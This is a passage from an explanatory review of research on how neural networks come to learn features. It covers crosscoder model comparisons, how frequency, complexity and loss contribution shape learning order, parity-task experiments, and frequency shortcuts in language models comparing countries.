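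If a larger model replaces a smaller model's features instead of adding to them, researchers would need to compare the two models directly more than they would need a bigger dictionary. A catalog of the small model's features would be a poor guide to the large one. If the new mechanisms are common but hard to learn, a modest dictionary and ordinary text might be enough to detect them, but understanding them would be difficult, especially if they spread across several layers.

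A crosscoder fitted to a small and a large model together could help to tell these cases apart:

| What the larger model adds | How often its new features are active | Features found only in the smaller model |
|---|---|---|
| More and rarer features | Rarely | Few |
| Different features in the same number | No particular pattern | About as many as in the larger model |
| Common mechanisms that are hard to learn | Often | Few |

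Researchers could then remove each new feature and measure how much the larger model's loss rises. They could also train the small model on text with many more examples of the same skill. The small model should then learn the feature if it was missing only because it was rare, but the extra examples should help much less if the feature is hard to learn. Experiments with biographies and other facts support rarity as the explanation for that kind of knowledge, but they leave the question open for general skills.

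Crosscoders can compare two models of different widths, but *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) warns that the standard kind favors shared features, because each latent reduces the loss most when it helps to reconstruct both models' activations. A standard crosscoder would therefore tend to hide features that only one model has. The comparison would also need a second small model trained with a different random seed, to show how many differences arise without any change in size. Repeating the comparison with several dictionary sizes would help researchers avoid mistaking a fragment of a common feature for a rare new one.

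## What besides loss contribution decides the order?

A feature that would lower the loss a great deal can still appear late in training because it is hard to learn or because it builds on something the network has not learned yet. Multitask sparse parity could not show either effect, since its tasks were equally complex and none was a step toward another. In other experiments, where tasks differ in difficulty or combine, the ranking by loss contribution often fails to predict the order in which they are learned.

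### Tasks that networks learn only with their parts

*On the creation of narrow AI* (Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark, 2025) extends the parity problem so that tasks can be combined. In each of four basic tasks, the network gives the parity of a separate set of 4 bits out of 64. In the combined task, it gives the parity of all 16 of those bits.

The five tasks made up equal shares of the training examples, so they had the same use frequency. Solving any of them saves 1 bit on each of its examples, so they also had the same loss contribution. Small networks trained on this mix still learned the basic tasks first. Of 40 networks with two hidden layers, 27 then learned the combined task within 2 billion examples, and most of those needed fewer than 200 million.

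The researchers also trained 40 networks on the combined task alone, which raised its share of the examples from 20% to 100% and its loss contribution by the same factor of five. None of the networks learned the task within 2 billion examples. If contribution alone decided what networks learn, this increase should have helped.

The likely reason is that the network has to find the right bits, and there are about 490 trillion ways to choose 16 bits out of 64 but only 635,376 ways to choose 4. Knowing 15 of the 16 bits gives no information about the answer, so finding only some of them doesn't lower the loss on the combined task. Each basic task depends on only four bits, so the network can lower its loss by learning one basic task at a time. Once it computes the four small parities, it only has to combine four values to solve the combined task.

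Networks with a single hidden layer have no later layer in which to combine the parts. They learned the combined task less often, in 19 of 40 runs, and much more slowly. But they still did better than the networks trained only on the combined task, so combining the parts in a later layer can't be the whole explanation.

Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark call the task "fairly contrived" and do not know whether effects this strong occur in real tasks. Parity is an extreme case, since many language skills probably help somewhat even when half learned.

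### Learning time as difficulty divided by frequency

Minniti and colleagues derive a rule that includes both frequency and difficulty. They start from a single step of gradient descent, with learning rate η, down the slope of the loss averaged over all examples.

Pick the direction in parameter space that would build feature k. On the examples that use this feature, let s_k be the average steepness of the loss in that direction. Suppose the other examples push for and against this direction about equally, so that they cancel out. The examples that use the feature are a fraction p_k of the total, so each step moves the network a distance of about η p_k s_k toward the feature. If it has to travel a distance d_k before the feature works reliably, the number of steps is

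T_k ≈ d_k / (η p_k s_k)

Minniti and colleagues call the ratio d_k / s_k the conditional complexity, κ_k, and they call the use frequency the demand. With a constant learning rate, the rule becomes

T_k ∝ κ_k / p_k

The complexity is conditional because the distance and the steepness both depend on what the network has already learned. Take two invented features. A is useful on 1% of tokens and has a complexity of 1, so it takes 100 units of time. B is useful on 2% of tokens. Its complexity is 6 for a network that lacks A, which means 300 units of time, but only 1.5 for a network that has A, which means 75. The network learns A at time 100 and B at about time 175, although B is twice as common. (This ignores any progress on B before time 100.)

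The per-use gain does not appear in the rule, but it can affect when a feature is learned by changing the steepness of the slope. If a larger gain makes the slope steeper without lengthening the distance, the network learns the feature sooner, so both loss contribution and difficulty affect the order. If the steepness and the distance grow in proportion, their effects cancel, as in the simple case Kunstner and colleagues worked through.

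A weakness of the rule is that it can fit any result if κ_k is chosen after the fact. If a common feature appears late, one can always conclude that it was complex. Testing the rule therefore requires an estimate of complexity that does not depend on learning time. Minniti and colleagues tried this on a small transformer that learned to write numerals as English words. They estimated each feature's complexity from how many groups of parameters changed as the network learned it. Features that appeared later tended to be rarer and to have a lower ratio of frequency to estimated complexity, as the rule predicts, but the researchers describe their estimate as a simple proxy.

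Artificial tasks allow better control. Minniti and colleagues gave a network 64 tasks, each the parity of two bits, with frequencies that followed Zipf's law. Frequency and learning time had a rank correlation of −0.80, where −1 would mean the network learned the tasks in exact order from most to least common. The correlation was −0.77 and −0.71 in two runs with new starting weights, and −0.71 and −0.63 when the researchers reassigned the frequencies among the tasks. Frequency therefore has a strong effect when tasks are equally complex, but it leaves a good deal of the order unexplained. Tasks that share input bits may account for some of the rest. As in the earlier parity experiments, learning any task reduced the loss by the same amount per use, so more frequent tasks also contributed more to the loss, and the result does not separate the two effects.

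In another experiment, the answer to each "child" task depended on the answer to a "parent" task and on the parity of two more bits. The researchers varied how much more often the children appeared in the training data than their parents:

| Frequency of a child relative to its parent | Children learned before their parents |
|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0 of 96 |
| 2 | 7 of 96 |
| 5 | 73 of 96 |

Under the rule, the network learns a child before its parent when the child's advantage in frequency outweighs its extra difficulty. The reversal between ratios of 2 and 5 suggests that most children were two to five times as hard to learn as their parents. The reversal also shows that the parents were not strict prerequisites, because the network could learn a child's answer directly.

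In a hierarchy of 60 tasks with more levels, learning time was almost exactly proportional to 1/p_k, and each extra level added only about 14% to it. This effect of depth is far weaker than the one Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark found. One possible reason is that the hierarchy combines parts with the rule "0 only if both parts are 1", under which either part lowers the loss on its own. The tasks also add just two bits per level, so learning a child without its parent is much easier than finding 16 bits at once.

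### Equal contributions, unequal difficulty

A feature's difficulty can affect when a network learns it, even when loss contribution is equal. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained a network to give two answers about each list of 32 bits. The easy answer was a copy of one bit, and the hard answer was the parity of four others. Each answer was 0 as often as 1, and the network had to give both for every list, so the two features had the same use frequency and the same loss contribution. The network learned the easy one almost at once and the hard one much later, though it eventually got both right every time.

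The study mainly examined how strongly a network represents each feature, measured as the share of variation in the network's internal activity that the feature explains. The easy feature explained far more than the hard one, even after the network had fully learned both. Training on the hard feature first narrowed the gap but did not close it.

A feature present in 10% of the examples also explained less of the activity than an equally complex feature present in 50%. But the two features differ in loss contribution as well as frequency. If an answer is 0 in 90% of cases, a network that always predicts this proportion has a loss of 0.47 bits, compared with 1 bit if the answer is 0 in half of cases, so learning the rarer feature can reduce the loss by less than half as much.

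These results suggest that reading a model's features off its internal activity can mislead, because the most prominent features may be the simplest ones instead of the most useful. The strength of a feature's representation also doesn't reliably show when the network learned it. In one type of image network, shape had the strongest representation even though the network learned it more slowly than color or texture.

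How hard a feature is to learn can also outweigh how useful it is. *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (2021) found that when several properties of an image predicted the label equally well, networks consistently relied on some over others, such as color over orientation. It attributes this to simple cues having many more parameter settings that implement them. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) tested cues that were not equally predictive and found that an image network could rely on the object that covered more pixels even when a smaller object predicted the label better.

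Paren (2026), in *Sometimes less is more*, set up a starker contrast. Each example contained five simple features that matched the right answer 60% of the time and one complex feature that always matched it. Each simple feature can lower the loss by only 0.03 bits, whereas the complex one can lower it by a full bit, more than 30 times as much.

In its hardest version, the complex feature was the parity of 7 bits hidden among 14. A small transformer failed to learn it in 100,000 steps, both with a fixed set of 8,000 examples and with fresh examples at every step, probably for different reasons. With 8,000 examples and no competing features, the same kind of transformer could learn parities hidden among 16 bits, so the competing features seem to have interfered. With fresh examples, it failed on parities of this size even without competing features, although those runs were shorter.

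A plain feed-forward network improved when it got fresh examples, while the transformer often got worse. The order in which features appear may therefore depend on the architecture. But the two networks also differed in size and training settings, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of architecture.

Paren also found an effect of repetition that neither frequency nor contribution can explain. Transformers trained for 10,000 steps on a single parity hidden among 18 bits. With 8,000 distinct examples, each repeated many times, they reached 76% accuracy on new examples. With 80,000 distinct examples, they did no better than guessing, although the feature was still useful in every example and the total number of examples processed was similar. Training on the larger set for ten times as many steps raised accuracy to 100%. Two equally useful features of natural text might also take different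 times to learn if one keeps occurring in the same phrases and the other in new ones, but the experiments did not include text.

### When simple patterns are also common

In natural data, simplicity and loss contribution are hard to tell apart. In *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024) tested whether networks learn simple statistics before complicated ones. For images, the simplest statistics are the average values of single pixels, followed by the correlations between pairs of pixels.

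They edited images of one class so that these averages and correlations matched another class. To a person, an edited picture of an airplane still looks largely like an airplane. After about 1,000 training steps, one network assigned over 40% of the edited images to the class whose statistics they matched, compared with the 10% expected from guessing. Later in training, the networks relied less on these statistics and more on complicated patterns.

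For language, they generated two kinds of artificial text. One matched the token frequencies of the Pile, and the other also matched its frequencies of neighboring token pairs. They measured the loss of Pythia checkpoints on both. Loss reached an early low point on the first kind before the second, in both cases within the first few hundred training steps. It then rose for a while as the models learned patterns that the artificial text lacked. The curves were similar across random seeds, and the early part was similar in models from 14 million to 12 billion parameters.

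The order is consistent with both a preference for simplicity and a ranking by contribution to loss. Belrose and colleagues suggest that networks may learn simple statistics first because these account for more of the loss at the start of training. A rough calculation for text supports this. Guessing uniformly over 50,000 tokens gives a loss of 15.6 bits per token, or about 4 to 5 bits per byte if a token averages three to four bytes. Knowing the token frequencies lowers the loss to 2.89 bits per byte, a reduction of at least 1 bit. Knowing the pair frequencies lowers it to 2.04, a further reduction of 0.85, so the simpler statistic also contributes more.

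Simplicity and loss contribution overlap partly because a longer pattern can never be more common than a shorter one it contains. For example, every occurrence of a three-word phrase is also an occurrence of its last two words. The longer pattern could still contribute more if it reduced the loss much more per occurrence, but simple patterns are more frequent on average.

Observing the order in which a model learns features of natural text therefore cannot settle the question. The controlled experiments show that both frequency and complexity affect the order. Minniti and colleagues found an effect of frequency when they kept complexity equal, and Lampinen and colleagues kept frequency and contribution equal and still found that complexity had an effect.

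### Why a shared order does not reveal its cause

In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked whether different language models learn skills in the same order. They tested checkpoints of models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters on 91 tasks. Of these, 53 were simple, such as turning "run" into "running", and 38 combined several operations, such as turning "run" into "RUNNING". For each model and task, the researchers recorded the first checkpoint with at least 80% accuracy.

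Models from several families, trained on different texts, learned the tasks in similar orders. Copying came first, followed by changes between upper and lower case, grammatical forms, translation and finally harder or combined tasks. Across 45 pairs of models, the rank correlation between their orders averaged 0.81 and ranged from 0.64 to 0.93. It was 0.87 for Amber and Crystal, which are the same size, although one had much more computer code in its training text.

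In 54 of 76 cases, the combined task appeared no earlier than either of its two parts. In 19 it came before one part, and in 3 before both. If the three tasks appeared in random order without ties, the combined task would come last only a third of the time.

The scoring could produce much of this pattern by itself. Suppose a model performs each of two steps correctly 85% of the time, and the errors are independent. It passes the 80% threshold on both simple tasks but gets the combined task right only 72% of the time. The combined task then appears later even if learning the parts didn't help the model learn it.

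The agreement between models also depends on the definition of learning time. Liu, Sun and colleagues repeated the analysis with relative thresholds, counting a task as learned when a model reached a given fraction of its own best score:

| When a task counts as learned | Mean rank correlation, 36 pairs | Lowest correlation |
|---|---|---|
| At 50% accuracy | 0.86 | 0.60 |
| At 80% accuracy for three checkpoints in a row | 0.79 | 0.60 |
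| At half of the model's best score | 0.53 | 0.09 |
| At 80% of the model's best score | 0.50 | 0.08 |

They point out that a weak model whose best score is poor can reach half of that score early without having learned the skill. That is a good reason to prefer fixed thresholds, but fixed thresholds mix when a model learns a task with how well it eventually does. A task on which every model ends up doing badly will come late in every model's order. Tasks that a model never learns tie for last place, which further raises the correlation between the models' orders if they fail on the same tasks.

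Even if every model learned skills in the same order, that would not show that loss contribution causes the order. All of these models learn to predict text that people wrote, much of it from the web. Copying is simple and useful in nearly all such text, so every explanation predicts that models learn it early. Skills probably have similar frequencies, gains per use, difficulty and prerequisites from one model to the next, and any of these could produce the shared order. Liu, Sun and colleagues did not measure how often the skills they studied are useful in the training text or how much loss each one saves.

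To identify a cause, researchers have to change one factor and keep the others fixed. In *Logic Before Language*, Cheng, Aletras and Valentino (2026) changed what a model had learned before it saw any ordinary text. They trained a model of 254 million parameters on 2.5 billion tokens of formal logical derivations written in symbols instead of words. They then replaced the parts of the network tied to the symbol vocabulary and trained the model on about 100 billion tokens of web text.

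On 17 of the tasks from the study by Liu, Sun and colleagues, this model reached a mean accuracy of 80% with 36 billion fewer tokens of web text than a model without the logic training. Its final accuracy was 87%, compared with 77% for the other model. Both models trained on the same web text, so the skills were equally common in their data. The difference must have come from the models' starting states, as the idea of conditional complexity predicts. Training first on sorting and set operations instead gave a final accuracy of 77%, so extra training alone does not explain the gain.

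The evidence comes from only one full run per condition. The researchers also selected tasks that at least one of the models with symbolic training had mastered, which favors those models over the one without symbolic training. Still, the final losses of the logic-trained model and the ordinary one differed by only about 0.014 bits per token, so this is another case of models with different skills but nearly the same mean loss.

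### A shortcut before the correct method

A network can also answer the same question in different ways during training. In *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied questions such as whether France or Brazil is larger. Brazil is larger, but France appears about three times as often in the training text. A model might choose the more frequent name, always choose the name in a certain position, or compare the two areas.

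To find out which method a language model was using, the researchers asked it about every pair in both orders. They then fitted a simple statistical model to predict its choices from the frequencies, positions and true values of the two names. If the predictions got much worse without one of these, the language model was probably relying on it.

They trained models of 163 million parameters on 1.1 billion tokens, most of it natural text. Because models this small did not learn to compare countries from natural text alone, the researchers added sentences that stated the correct result of a comparison. They varied the share of these sentences:

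| Share of comparison sentences | What the model relied on, in order |
|---|---|
| None | Frequency, then position |
| 0.01% | Frequency, then position |
| 0.1% | Frequency, then position, then the true values from about step 2,500 |
| 1% | Frequency, then the true values within the first 1,000 steps |

The reliance on frequency peaked at about step 200 in every case. Ranking features by their contribution to loss can explain this if the ranking covers the whole training text. Learning how common each name is improves predictions throughout the text, and the model then also uses frequency in comparisons, where it is less suitable and can even be harmful. Early checkpoints tend to choose the more frequent country even when the question asks which is smaller, and that country is usually the larger one.

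The reliance on position is harder to explain this way, because always choosing the first name, or always the last, is right only half the time. Chan and colleagues suggest that each phase reflects the easiest useful feature the model can learn at that point. They do not identify the mechanism that produces the preference for a position.

Whether the model ever learned the correct method depended on the density of comparison sentences, with a threshold somewhere between 0.01% and 0.1%. The researchers think that below this threshold, learning to compare reduces the loss too little to displace the shortcuts. But because the total amount of text was fixed, ten times the density also meant ten times as many comparison sentences, so the experiment can't show whether density or number mattered. In the biography experiments by Gu and colleagues, training much longer at the same density hardly helped.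 This suggests that density matters more, but those experiments tested memorized facts rather than a general method.

The researchers also kept the share at 0.1% and made all countries about equally common in both the natural text and the added sentences. The reliance on frequency almost disappeared, and the correct method appeared earlier. They had to select different passages of natural text to do this, so other differences in content may have contributed to these results.

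The same phases appeared in OLMo-2 models trained without added comparison sentences. At the first available checkpoint of the 32-billion-parameter model, frequency best predicted its choices on 15 of 18 kinds of question. When asked which country is larger, this model began to use the true areas after about 400 billion tokens, and the 13-billion-parameter model did so after about 1 trillion. The 1- and 7-billion-parameter models never did, and kept relying on position.

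Learning the correct method did not fully remove the first shortcut. Late in training, the small models that had learned to compare areas were still more accurate when the larger country was also the one mentioned more often.
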